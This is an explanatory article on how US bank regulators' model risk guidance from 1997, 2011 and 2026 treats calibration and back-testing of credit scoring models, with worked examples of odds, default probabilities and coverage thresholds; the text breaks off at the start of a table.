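# Model risk management guidance for credit scoring models and its requirements for calibration testing

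## Credit scores, default probabilities and what calibration means

Credit scoring uses statistics to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. A credit scoring model, or scorecard, turns facts about a borrower (payment record, current debts, years at the same address) into a number, and lenders use that number to decide whom to lend to, how much, and at what interest rate. Calibration is how closely the default probabilities that a model predicts match the default rates that follow. If a model gives a group of borrowers a 2% probability of default, about 2% of them should default. If 4% do, the lender has probably charged too little interest and set aside too little money, even if the model ranked every borrower correctly by risk.

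Three federal agencies supervise US banks and publish guidance on checking such models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises state savings associations and the state-chartered banks outside that system. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with a shorter text that sets no enforceable standards. The OCC announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also rescinded its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

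### How a scorecard is built

A modeler starts from old accounts whose outcome the lender knows. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its credit card examination manual whose text dates from March 2007, the sample normally includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The rejected applicants have no repayment record, so the modeler has to infer whether they would have repaid. Without this step, called reject inference, the model would learn only from applicants the bank had approved.

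Each lender sets its own definitions of "good" and "bad". For prime credit cards, "bad" usually covers accounts that are 90 or more days past due or that the bank has charged off (written off as a loss). Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, instead classified a loan as bad if it went 60 or more days past due in its first 18 months or was charged off at any time. They classified a loan as good if it was at least 18 months old and had never been more than 30 days past due. A loan that once fell 45 days behind and then caught up belongs to neither group.

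Next the modeler looks for characteristics that separate the two groups. There may be hundreds of candidates, such as type of residence or time with the current employer. The modeler narrows them to a much smaller set of predictive variables, leaving out any that the law forbids, such as race. A statistical method then assigns points to each possible answer, and the lender scores a new applicant by adding up the points for their answers. Many machine-learning models have no such table of points. The model that Sinay and colleagues trained, for example, produces a raw value between zero and one, which they had to convert into a conventional score.

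The score has no natural unit. Classic FICO scores, the best-known US credit bureau scores, run from 300 to 850. VantageScore, which the three bureaus introduced as a rival in 2006, originally ran from 501 to 990. The FDIC cautioned examiners that 660, a common marker of subprime lending on the FICO scale, might not mark it on the new scale, and that a VantageScore higher than a consumer's FICO score did not by itself make the consumer a better risk.

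### Odds, probabilities and points

What gives a score its meaning is the odds at that score, the number of good accounts for each bad one. The probability of default (PD) follows directly:

p = 1 / (1 + odds)

With 60 good accounts per bad one, one account in 61 is bad, so p is 1/61, or 1.64%. The formula assumes that every account is either good or bad. Suppose a tenth of a portfolio falls in between, as with the borrower who was 45 days late, and the rest splits 19 to 1. The formula gives 5%, but only 4.5% of all the accounts are bad. A PD also applies to a particular outcome window, the period after scoring over which the lender watches for default, often 12 to 24 months. Two models can give the same borrower quite different PDs and both be right if they use different definitions of bad, such as 60 and 90 days past due, or different windows, such as one year and two.

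Lenders commonly lay out the scale so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds. Here is a scale on which 20 points double the odds and a score of 200 means 60 to 1:

| Score | Good accounts per bad account | PD |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 30 | 3.23% |
| 200 | 60 | 1.64% |
| 220 | 120 | 0.83% |
| 240 | 240 | 0.41% |

At these low levels of risk, doubling the odds nearly halves the PD. The drop is proportionally smaller for risky borrowers. For example, doubling the odds from 1 to 2 lowers the PD from 50% to 33%.

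The general rule uses the logarithm of the odds, because taking logarithms turns each doubling into a step of equal size:

score = base score + (points to double the odds / ln 2) × (ln odds − ln base odds)

Sinay and colleagues set their scale so that a score of 650 corresponds to odds of 4.7 and every additional 30 points doubles the odds. A score of 650 therefore corresponds to a PD of 17.5%. At 680, the odds are 9.4 and the PD is 9.6%.

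A newly fitted model may well get the odds wrong, and the sample is one reason. A modeler might fit a logistic regression (the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome) to equal numbers of good and bad accounts when the real portfolio has 30 good accounts for every bad one. Without reweighting, the model will understate every borrower's odds of being good about thirtyfold. Adding ln 30, roughly 3.4, to every predicted log odds corrects this. The correction changes every PD but not the order of the borrowers.

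Bankers use "calibration" for several of these operations. The FDIC chapter applies it to the whole process of converting scores into default rates, and also to changes of scale, such as compressing a scale so that the odds double every 20 points instead of every 31. Changing only the scale does not affect accuracy, because each borrower keeps the same PD with a new score. Recalibration in the narrower sense means changing the mapping from score to probability, without rebuilding the model, so that predictions match outcomes again.

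### Rank-ordering and calibration

Rank-ordering, which statisticians also call discrimination, is a model's ability to score riskier borrowers below safer ones. A model can rank borrowers just as well even when its calibration fails. The appendix to the OCC's 1997 bulletin *Credit Scoring Models*, which the agency rescinded in 2026, illustrates this with a chart of odds against score.

Line A on the chart shows the odds in the development sample, the accounts used to build the scorecard. At a score of 200, there are 60 good accounts for each bad one. Line B runs parallel to line A but lower, with only 30 good accounts per bad one at 200, so the bad rate at that score has risen from 1.64% to 3.23%. The odds on line B still improve as the score rises, and the relative risk of any two scores is unchanged. The OCC noted that model developers often assert that "a model is valid if it continues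 to rank ...", and the model behind line B meets that standard. The OCC accepted this use of "valid" but pointed out that the overall performance of the applicants might still have declined.

On a scale where 20 points double the odds, the drop from A to B equals 20 points. A borrower who scores 220 now has the same risk as a borrower who scored 200 before. In principle, the repair is easy. The bank can subtract 20 points from every score, or keep the scores and assign new PDs to them.

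Line C is worse because it is flatter. Good and bad accounts have become harder to tell apart, so the ranking has weakened too. The bulletin gives no figures for line C, but suppose the odds are 30 at a score of 200 and it now takes 40 points to double them. At a score of 240 the odds are then 60, rather than the 240 implied by the scale in the table. The model understates the PD about twofold at 200 and about fourfold at 240, and no single shift of the scores can correct both. A bank could still assign accurate PDs to the scores by changing the slope of the mapping from scores to odds, but this would not restore the lost separation between good and bad accounts.

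Something like line B is close to normal for a bank that buys its scores. Credit bureaus publish odds charts showing how often borrowers at each score have gone bad across an industry. The FDIC expected the ranking to hold generally from bank to bank, but the odds behind each score to differ with the bank's market. In its example, the chart shows 1 bad account in 20 at some score, but the bank is finding 5 in 20. The PD is therefore 25% instead of 5%, and the odds are 3 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. The FDIC concluded that calibration "most likely is needed".

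The data of Sinay and colleagues show the same separation inside a single model. They took 19,895 loans that they had kept out of training, sorted them by raw model output into 20 groups of about 1,000, and computed the log odds in each group. They then fitted two curves from raw output to log odds, a straight line and a cubic. Both curves rise all the way, so both keep the borrowers in the same order, apart from ties that arise when scores are rounded to whole numbers. The odds come out differently:

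| Scaled score | Intended odds | Observed odds, straight line | Observed odds, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 650 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| 680 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

For borrowers with a score of 650, the straight line gives a bad rate of 13.2% and the cubic gives 18.9%, compared with the PD of 17.5% that a lender might take the score to mean. The paper describes no sample of later loans, so the comparison shows how well each curve fits the existing data but not how well either would forecast.

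A bank therefore cannot check calibration with a measure of ranking. The most familiar such measure in credit scoring is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative shares of bad and good accounts as scores rise. Dennis Glennon of the OCC explained at a workshop for bankers, whose slides the agency collected in *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models* (2006), that the statistic does not compare predicted values with actual ones. Halving every PD that a model produces, for example, leaves the statistic unchanged.

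A portfolio's overall bad rate can differ from the forecast even when the model is well calibrated at each score. The OCC's 1997 bulletin describes mail solicitations in which losses far exceeded projections, although borrowers in each score range performed almost as the model had predicted. Too many people with weak scores had accepted the offer, and too few with strong ones. Suppose the PDs in two score bands are 1% and 5%, and the bank expects 70% of its new customers to come from the safer band. It would forecast a bad rate of 2.2%. If only 30% come from that band, the rate will be 3.8%, even with perfect calibration at each score. The overall rate can also match the forecast when the model is miscalibrated, because errors can cancel. Predictions of 1% and 5% for two groups of equal size average 3%, and so do outcomes of 2% and 4%.

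### Which uses need the probabilities

How much calibration matters depends on how the bank uses the score. According to the OCC's 2006 workshop programme, lenders generally develop scores for underwriting (the decision to approve or decline) and account management to identify relative risk, while pricing and capital allocation require estimates of absolute risk. Speakers in another session classed ranking delinquent borrowers, so that collectors know whom to pursue first, as a discrimination task and loss forecasting as a prediction task. The speakers were giving their own views, not setting requirements for banks.

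The cutoff score, below which a bank declines applicants, is the standard example of a use that needs only ranking. If the odds fall from line A to line B, a bank on the 20-point scale can, without stating a PD, raise its cutoff from 200 to 220 so that the marginal borrower is again a 60-to-1 risk. The FDIC chapter lists adjusting the cutoff among the most common and often the easiest responses to a scorecard whose performance has deteriorated.

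But this works only if the bank adjusts the cutoff often, using recent evidence. According to the 1997 bulletin, a new borrower's creditworthiness can take up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. A bank that waits for full results may spend that time approving applicants near the cutoff who are twice as risky as it believes. The bank also needs at least a rough idea of the odds that an account will go bad to choose the initial cutoff, because it must weigh the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of extra bad accounts.

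Errors in the PD matter more for pricing. Suppose a lender loses 60% of the balance on each bad account. On $100 million of loans at a score of 200, spread evenly over accounts of similar size, line A implies losses of about $0.98 million and line B about $1.94 million. An interest rate set to cover the first figure does not cover the second, even though borrowers at 240 are still safer than borrowers at 200. Loss forecasts are off by the same amount. So are reserves, the allowance that a bank holds against expected credit losses under the accounting standard ASC Topic 326, to the extent that the bank computes them from these PDs. (The OCC (2026) has issued a new version of its examiners' booklet on such allowances.) The PD is also an input to capital models. The internal ratings-based approach of Basel II, an international accord on bank capital, uses a bank's own PD estimates to calculate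 how much capital it must hold.

### Terms used in checking a model

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), now in force, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including decisions based on their output. The rescinded 2011 guidance, summarized in the agency's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), traced the risk to two main sources, errors in a model and misuse of a sound one. Poor calibration can be either. A pricing model with wrong PDs contains an error, while a bank that sets prices from a score designed only to rank borrowers is misusing the score.

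Model validation is the set of checks a bank uses to establish that a model performs as expected and to learn the model's limits. Both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance associate validation with effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

Outcomes analysis is the part of validation that compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes, and back-testing is one form of it. The 2026 guidance mentions back-testing but does not define it. The 2011 letter defines it as a comparison of forecasts with outcomes in a period that the developers did not use to build the model, over the same horizon as the forecast. To back-test a 12-month PD, a bank therefore needs accounts from outside the development period, each with a full 12 months of repayment history.

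## What US guidance has asked of calibration evidence, from 1997 to 2026

Since 1997, US bank regulators have told banks to compare the performance a scoring model predicts with actual performance. Their wording has become milder. The OCC's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring stated what bank management "must" do, the 2011 guidance on model risk stated what banks "should" do, and the 2026 guidance mostly describes what "sound practice" involves. Only the 2026 guidance is in force, but a bank that wrote its validation policy before April 2026 probably had the older texts in mind, which cover several points that the new one leaves out.

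### The 1997 bulletin: actual against expected performance

The OCC (1997) addressed its bulletin to national banks and extended it to federal savings associations in November 2015. Bank management had to validate or revalidate its scoring models "regularly", review tracking reports, and act when a model's performance deteriorated. In a news release on the day of publication, the OCC (1997) said that validation included comparing actual with expected performance. Examiners had found banks whose staff lacked the training to monitor a scorecard, and others whose information systems hindered tracking.

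In the appendix, the OCC called this comparison an integral part of validation. The expected figures are the odds the modeler estimated at each score when developing the model. The bank then needs to measure actual performance soon after it starts using the scorecard. Without that early measurement, the OCC explained, a bank cannot evaluate the size and direction of the effect of later market changes on the model. Suppose a scorecard predicts a bad rate of 2% and the bank finds 3% two years later. An early bad rate of 3% would mean the model never fitted this bank's customers, while an early rate of 2% would mean something has changed since.

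Accounts take time to go bad, so the OCC divided the monitoring reports into two groups. Front-end reports compare current applicants with those used to build the model. For example, a population stability analysis compares the actual distribution of scores with the expected one, and a characteristic analysis makes a similar comparison for individual items such as time at an address. These reports need no repayment history, so a bank can produce them almost at once. Back-end reports track the accounts, including delinquency by score, often by vintage (accounts opened in the same period), and the performance of overrides, where staff approved an applicant below the cutoff or declined one above it.

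Only the back-end reports contain direct evidence of calibration. The score distribution can stay as expected while the bad rate at every score doubles, as on line B of the OCC's chart. The front-end reports still show when a change in the mix of applicants is likely to move the overall bad rate even though the PD at each score remains correct.

The OCC also recommended a portfolio chronology log, a dated record of events relevant to lending, and noted that many banks did not keep one. If a bank loosened its income checks in March and delinquencies rose among accounts opened from April, a validator could see from the log that the looser checks, rather than the scorecard, might be the cause.

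How often a bank had to report depended on how many loans it made. The OCC wanted large-volume banks to report quarterly, if not monthly, and accepted that smaller ones might need 6 to 12 months, or longer, to make enough loans for a valid statistical analysis. But a calibration test also needs loans that have gone bad. Elsewhere in the appendix, the OCC acknowledged that for some products, such as certain small business loans, even a large lender might need several quarters or years to accumulate enough bad accounts. A large bank could therefore report every quarter and still have little evidence about its PDs.

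Scorecard vendors usually supply a list of recommended validation procedures, with a minimum sample size that varies by vendor. The OCC regarded those procedures as the least a bank should do and did not list its own to replace them, so the minimum calibration evidence expected of a bank depended partly on its scorecard vendor.

Some situations called for extra work:

- **New markets.** A bank could temporarily use an existing scorecard in a new market if a preliminary analysis suggested that the two populations were compatible. It then had to repeat the kind of analysis it had done at implementation, either beforehand or soon after, for example within three months.
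- **Downturns.** Banks had adopted small business scorecards in prosperous times, and the OCC wanted them to retest the predictions when business conditions worsened.
- **Two scores used together.** A card issuer might select customers by both a credit score and a score that predicts who will carry a balance. It would then approve some applicants with weak credit scores and reject some with strong ones, so the OCC told such banks to analyze results by the two scores jointly.

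The appendix sets no threshold at which a scorecard fails. The OCC did not treat replacement as automatic even for the flatter line C on its chart. The decision was to depend on the bank's tolerance for risk, the volume of business it wanted, and whether the losses from extra bad accounts outweighed the cost of a new scorecard.

The OCC listed four possible responses to an unexpected change in performance. A bank could move the cutoff, tighten its underwriting policy (by requiring more collateral, for instance), build or buy a new model, or do nothing if it had good evidence that the change was small and temporary. The list does not include recalibration. Moving the cutoff has much the same effect for a bank that only approves or declines applications, but the list was of little help to a bank that sets interest rates from its PDs, because moving the cutoff does not correct them.

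### Back-testing enters the picture

In 2000, the OCC's *Risk Modeling* (Bulletin 2000-16) covered financial models of all kinds, including credit scoring models. It set out three general validation procedures: independent review of a model's logic, comparison with other models, and comparison of predictions with later events. The OCC called the third "back testing" and wanted banks to do it "continually" once a model was in use. It also expected banks to have formal policies to ensure that they tested results against outcomes, particularly for models that had been in use for a reasonable time.

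The bulletin gives an example from mortgage lending that applies equally well to default. A bank assumes a certain share of borrowers will repay early when interest rates change, and it compares that assumption with actual repayments each month. If repayments respond more strongly than projected over several months, the assumption is systematically wrong. The evidence is a run of errors in one direction, and no single error has to reach a minimum size. The idea remains in later guidance, as "consistently" in the 2011 text and "persistent" in the 2026 text.

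The OCC also observed that many models make projections conditional on the state of the economy, and that a bank can check these too. Suppose a model gives a PD of 2% if unemployment stays at 4% and 3% if it rises to 6%. If unemployment rises to 6% and 3% of the accounts default, the conditional forecast was accurate, although a bank that had planned on 2% would still have lost money.

The OCC used Bulletin 2000-16 as the general framework for its 2006 workshop for bankers. In its slides, the OCC (2006) recommended ongoing comparisons of forecasts with actual results wherever one model's output becomes another model's input, as when a bank feeds PDs into a loss forecast. In the closing slides, it described validation as a process and "Not a 'pass-fail' test", and told bankers that tools existed, or that they could develop them, to assess the accuracy of forecasts in addition to discriminatory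 power. The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) later replaced the bulletin.

### The 2011 guidance: a range of tests and a strict idea of back-testing

The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued the 2011 guidance on April 4, 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in June 2017. The guidance divided validation into three core elements: evaluation of the model's design, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis. Its passages on outcomes analysis are more detailed than anything in the guidance now in force.

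The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote that accuracy matters for models that forecast future values, while discriminatory power matters for models that rank risks. In these terms, a scorecard that a lender uses only to apply a cutoff is a ranking model. If the lender also uses it to set interest rates, it is a forecasting model too, so the validator has to check its accuracy.

The agencies called for a range of tests in outcomes analysis because every test has weaknesses. They noted that some tests are better at checking rank-ordering and others at checking "absolute forecast accuracy". That phrase is the closest the 2011 text comes to a request for evidence of calibration. A validation report on a pricing model that contained only a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would have been inadequate, because that statistic does not measure the accuracy of the forecasts. The agencies also warned that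 statistical tests often cannot clearly reject a false hypothesis or confirm a true one from a sample.

Back-tests were to use data from outside the development period, and they would generally compare outcomes with expected ranges or statistical confidence intervals around the forecasts. A result outside the interval did not condemn the model. It obliged the bank to investigate any discrepancy that was significant in size or frequency and to decide among three explanations:

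- The model omits something material. For instance, borrowers may have taken on a new kind of debt that does not appear in their credit files.
- The model contains the right factors but combines them wrongly, perhaps by assuming a straight-line relationship where the real one bends.
- The difference is random, and the model is performing acceptably.

Modelers usually set aside part of their data, called a holdout sample, and check the finished model on it. The 2011 guidance called this check an important part of development but not a substitute for back-testing. If a holdout is drawn at random from the development period, its loans come from the same economy and lending policy as the loans that trained the model. If the bad rate has since doubled, the holdout will not show it. Sinay and colleagues also compared their two curves on a holdout sample, so a bank applying the 2011 text could not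 have counted that comparison as a back-test.

The only extended example of back-testing in the guidance comes from trading. Banks forecast a value-at-risk, a loss that they expect to exceed on only a small share of days, and then count how often they exceed it. With about 250 trading days a year, evidence builds up quickly. A 12-month PD takes a year to produce its first complete result, and the next non-overlapping group of accounts takes another year. The agencies still wanted banks to back-test models with long horizons, and in the meantime to use "early warning" measures that start very shortly after introduction, along with trend analysis. These measures could supplement the long back-test but not replace it.

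The guidance left much to judgment. The agencies wrote that back-testing is "not a straightforward, mechanical process" and that its purpose is to test the model, not individual forecast values. If one score band out of ten has more defaults than predicted, that alone therefore does not settle whether the model is sound. Banks had to justify and document their choice of tests and their interpretation of the results.

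### Thresholds, recalibration and the annual review in 2011

A bank's policies were to promote targets for model accuracy and standards for acceptable discrepancies. In its cover letter, the Federal Reserve called the limits "predetermined thresholds of acceptability". Setting the limits in advance matters because a bank that chooses them after seeing the results can always choose ones that the model meets.

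If outcomes consistently fell outside the thresholds, the Federal Reserve guidance said that "model adjustment, recalibration, or redevelopment is warranted". An earlier passage was stricter and said that such models "should be redeveloped". For a parallel shift like line B, where the ranking is intact and new PDs would correct the error, the later passage allows recalibration but the earlier one appears to require redevelopment. The later passage seems the better guide to what the agencies intended, because it concludes the detailed discussion of outcomes analysis and names the alternatives.

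Recalibration had to follow the "principle of conservatism" and undergo independent review. The agencies did not explain how conservative a new PD should be. The natural reading is that a bank in doubt should choose the higher figure, but a PD that is deliberately too high is also miscalibrated. The agencies seem to have been aware of this problem, because elsewhere in the guidance they wanted banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed, warned that a conservative assumption may not remain conservative, and did not accept conservatism as an excuse for not improving a poor model. Where a model's output fed into public financial statements, adjustments for uncertainty also had to comply with accounting rules.

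A bank that adjusted a model was expected to run the old and new versions in parallel and compare both with realized outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed further changes or a complete redesign. This helps guard against recalibrating to noise. If a bank raises all its PDs by half after a bad quarter and the next quarter is normal, the original PDs will be closer to the realized outcomes.

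The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year to determine whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation work was sufficient. The review could end by affirming earlier work, so it did not require a new back-test each year. The agencies called full validation at some fixed interval "generally good practice" but did not specify the interval.

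A new scorecard has no outcomes to analyze. If a lack of data prevented necessary validation before first use, the bank had to document this, tell users and senior management, and limit the uncertainty with other controls. For example, a bank might have capped the volume of loans it approved with the scorecard until the first accounts matured.

### The 2021 booklet for examiners

In August 2021 the OCC published a booklet on model risk in the Comptroller's Handbook, its manual for examiners. The booklet reprinted passages of the 2011 guidance and added commentary and examination steps. A footnote referred examiners to the 1997 bulletin for guidance specific to credit scoring. The OCC rescinded the booklet, the 2011 guidance and the 1997 bulletin in April 2026.

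The booklet distinguished discriminatory power from "predictive power", its term for the accuracy of predictions. It added that a model built with a focus on one may not give the best possible result on the other.

For early warning, the OCC's booklet also suggested comparing a model's first results with results over the same length of time in an earlier sample, such as the development sample. For example, a bank can compare the share of new accounts that are 30 days past due after six months with the six-month share in the earlier sample, without waiting for the full outcome window. The booklet expanded the 2011 list of explanations for a miss to include changes in the economy or in business practices, and problems with the data. Examiners were to check whether the bank had considered all of these explanations, how it communicated its back-testing results, and whether it considered recalibrating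 or rebuilding models in response.

The glossary defined a performance threshold as a value, or range of values, that determines whether a bank accepts or rejects a model's performance. This definition is closer to a pass mark than anything on the 2006 slides, but the bank still had to choose the value.

The booklet defined back-testing inconsistently. Its examination steps repeated the 2011 definition, which required a sample period not used in development, but its glossary recognized both "in-sample back-testing" on the development period and "out-of-time back-testing" on another period. A bank that had tested its PDs only on development data could have called this back-testing under the glossary, but it would still have fallen short of the 2011 guidance, which the booklet was meant to support and which expressly ruled out in-sample fit as a substitute for back-testing.

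The OCC conceded that back-testing does not suit every model. A bank looking for money laundering, for instance, never learns how much suspicious activity took place in total, so it has no true figure to compare with its alerts. Credit scoring models are easier to back-test because a bank eventually sees whether each borrower it approved has repaid.

### The 2026 guidance: the bank's own thresholds

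Before the OCC withdrew the old guidance, it clarified in a 2025 bulletin (cited in its 2026 announcement) that the guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. The 2026 guidance dropped the annual review for all banks. In its cover letter to the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve attributed the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback and to advances in modeling.

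The 2026 guidance keeps outcomes analysis as a component of validation, alongside conceptual soundness and ongoing monitoring. Outcomes analysis is meant to assess a model's performance "relative to model objectives and business use", according to the Federal Reserve. Its forms include tests during development, reports from ongoing monitoring, and standalone exercises such as back-testing or outlier analysis (the study of unusually large errors). The bank's approach depends on the model's objectives, its methodology and the available data. Sound practice also involves reviewing whether the results are reasonable and testing further if the review shows a need.

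If the analysis reveals material errors, or persistent deviations outside the bank's "established performance thresholds", adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted". A separate passage on monitoring mentions overlays, which are judgmental corrections to a model's inputs or output, and leaves the choice of response to the bank's own policy on model deterioration. A lender whose PDs have become too low could therefore add a fixed margin to them while it recalibrates or redevelops the model.

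The timing and frequency of validation now vary with the model's purpose and method, the extent of changes to it, limits on the data and other practical constraints. The bank's effort also depends on the model's materiality, which combines the size of its effect on the business with the importance of its purpose. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it need only identify the model and monitor its performance and the conditions that could make it material. A scorecard for a small pilot product might be immaterial, but one that prices a large card portfolio probably would not be.

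### The 2011 and 2026 texts side by side

| Subject | 2011 guidance (rescinded) | 2026 guidance (in force) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing outputs with outcomes | A core element of validation | A component of validation | Kept |
| Ranking and accuracy | Different qualities that need different tests | No such distinction | Dropped |
| Number of tests | A range, since each has weaknesses | More testing if the results call for it | Softened |
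| Back-testing | Has a definition; banks should do it even for long horizons | One possible form of outcomes analysis, with no definition | Softened |
| Intervals around forecasts | The usual basis for comparison | No mention | Dropped |
| Tests during development | No substitute for back-testing | A form of outcomes analysis | Loosened |
| Early-warning measures | Banks should use them | No mention by name; monitoring continues | Softened |
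| Thresholds | The bank sets them in advance | The bank establishes them | Kept |
| Persistent misses | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" | Softened |
| Conditions on recalibration | Conservatism and independent review | None specific to recalibration | Dropped |
| Old and new versions in parallel | An important test of any adjustment | No mention | Dropped |
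| Frequency | Review at least annually | Varies with the model and its use | Dropped |

The change in the status of development tests could matter most for calibration. In 2011 the agencies considered holdout results useful but also required a later back-test. A bank can now describe its holdout results as outcomes analysis without contradicting the guidance. The 2026 text includes "out-of-time testing" among development tests. This kind of test uses loans from a later period, so it can detect a change in the bad rate that a random holdout would miss. If the modeler did not use those loans to build or tune the model, and each has a full outcome window, the test provides much of the same evidence as a back-test. However, it ends before the model goes into use, so it cannot detect later changes.

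Some of the losses are smaller than they appear in the table. Independent review is no longer listed as a condition of recalibration, but effective challenge still requires sufficiently independent people and covers the model's whole life. Recalibrating a material scorecard without any outside review would be hard to reconcile with effective challenge. The annual review had also been a modest duty, since a bank could meet it by affirming earlier work.

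The 2026 text also drops the distinction between ranking and accuracy, and the effect of this is harder to assess. It never mentions rank-ordering or discriminatory power, and it refers to accuracy mostly in passing, most directly where it discusses vendor models. A bank could try to satisfy it with ranking statistics alone. That may be defensible for a scorecard used only to apply a cutoff, but it is not for one used to set prices or reserves, because the text ties outcomes analysis to business use. Validators can still justify calibration testing under the new guidance, but they have to argue from how the model is used, whereas the 2011 text named forecast accuracy explicitly.

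The law firm Davis Polk describes the 2026 text as a deliberate move towards principles, and reports that many people had considered the 2011 guidance overly prescriptive yet unclear in key areas. Both criticisms apply to the 2011 guidance's treatment of calibration. It specified procedures, including which data to use, what to do when predictions missed actual outcomes and who should review the correction, but gave no indication of how large an error was acceptable.

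### No named test and no pass mark

Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance names a statistical test of calibration or sets a numerical limit on the gap between predicted and actual default rates. Neither text uses the word "calibration" on its own. Each uses "recalibration" twice, both times as something a bank might do to a model after finding a problem. The 1997 bulletin and its appendix use neither word.

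Two banks can therefore follow the same guidance and reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose both predict a default rate of 2% for a group of accounts and observe 2.6%, year after year. One bank allows the actual rate to exceed the forecast by up to a quarter, so its limit is 2.5% and the model fails. The other allows up to a half, so its limit is 3% and the model passes. If each bank set its limit beforehand, neither has departed from the 2011 or the 2026 guidance in this respect. An examiner who disagrees with the second bank has no number in the guidance to cite, and has to ask why a bank that relies on these PDs can tolerate default rates up to one and a half times its forecast, and whether it chose the limit with that use in mind.

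## Which lenders and models are covered, and which duties are binding

The agencies wrote the 2026 guidance mainly for banking organizations with more than $30 billion in total assets, and it is not binding on any of them. Two federal regulations set binding terms for validating a score. Regulation B, the rule against discrimination in lending, applies to nearly every lender but matters most to those that use age to score applicants. The bank capital rule explicitly requires back-testing, but only by the largest banks.

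### The $30 billion mark

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies expected the guidance to be "most relevant" to organizations above $30 billion. They generally excluded smaller organizations, which normally manage their models under their own internal practices. But the guidance may still be relevant to a smaller organization with significant exposure to model risk, either because its models are numerous and complex or because it does business outside traditional community banking.

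Two banks with $8 billion in assets may be treated differently under the guidance. A bank that makes mortgages and small business loans in its own region, buys a bureau score and has a loan officer read every file is probably not covered. One that lends online across the country and uses a dozen machine-learning scores to approve and price loans within seconds probably is. The agencies did not define "significant", so a bank whose status is unclear has to judge for itself whether it is covered. They also did not explain how to treat a $20 billion bank that belongs to a $60 billion holding company.

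The agencies also describe the $30 billion threshold differently in their cover documents. The OCC told community banks that the guidance applies to all of them, subject to the limitations in the text. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that the guidance generally does not apply to banks at or below $30 billion, to the extent that they lack significant exposure to model risk. The two statements can lead to the same result, but a small national bank that reads only the OCC's summary could easily conclude that it has more to do than a comparable state bank.

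Bulletin 2025-26, the OCC's October 2025 clarification on annual validation at community banks, is not among the documents the agency rescinded in April 2026, but it is mostly moot now that the annual review has been dropped.

### Credit unions and nonbank lenders

The guidance does not cover credit unions of any size. It defines the organizations it covers using the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which divides banks and their holding companies among the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. Credit unions have a different federal supervisor, the National Credit Union Administration, which did not join in the guidance.

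An independent nonbank lender, such as a mortgage company or an online lender without a bank charter, is also outside the guidance. But if a bank holding company owns the lender, the Federal Reserve supervises the whole group, and the group may have to manage the lender's scoring models.

The guidance can also affect nonbanks indirectly. Many online lenders score applicants for a partner bank that makes the loan. According to the Federal Reserve, sound practice for a bank that relies on such a vendor includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and comparing its output with outcomes. The partner bank may therefore ask the nonbank for default rates by score, even though no bank regulator does. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Orrick, notes that banks' service providers had also relied heavily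 on the old guidance.

### What counts as a model

The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The narrower 2026 definition drops "mathematical" and requires the method to be "complex". It also excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

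A logistic regression scorecard fits the agencies' description well, since a footnote says their principles apply to "traditional statistical and quantitative models". Although using a scorecard only requires adding up points, those points come from a statistical analysis of past accounts. A bank could still argue that a scorecard with eight characteristics is not "complex", since the agencies did not define the word. That argument is weak because the guidance treats complexity as something that varies between models and raises a model's inherent risk, which would make little sense if every simple model were already excluded.

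A policy rule such as "decline anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years" is deterministic, so it is not a model under this definition unless the bank derived it from a statistical analysis. A points table that managers drew up from experience alone probably isn't a model either. The guidance still covers a statistical model that includes some judgment. The agencies noted that outcomes analysis is a way to check expert judgment when a model's design relies on it heavily.

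The hardest coverage question for calibration is whether the table that converts scores to probabilities of default (PDs) counts as part of a model. Suppose a bank buys a bureau score and keeps a spreadsheet that assigns a PD of 4% to a score of 680. The safer reading is that the score and the table are one model, because the bank uses them together to set prices. A bank that sees the spreadsheet as simple arithmetic might leave it out of its model inventory, but an outdated table produces the error on line B of the OCC's old chart even when the score is correct.

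### Machine learning inside, generative and agentic AI outside

The guidance covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, and includes large language models. Agentic AI pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as requesting documents and then approving a loan, with limited human direction. A machine-learning model that estimates default probability from a borrower's data is neither, so the guidance covers a model like the one Sinay and colleagues trained if it also covers the bank using the model.

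The agencies left generative and agentic models out of the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still have to use their own risk management and governance practices to decide how to control them.

Many lending systems combine the two kinds. For example, a language model might read payslips and pass an income figure to a logistic regression, which produces the PD. The guidance covers the regression but not the language model. However, it treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of the model's risk, so a validator of the regression would still have reason to check the income figures. If the language model starts overstating incomes, the PDs will be too low even though the regression hasn't changed.

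| Lender and score | Inside the 2026 guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
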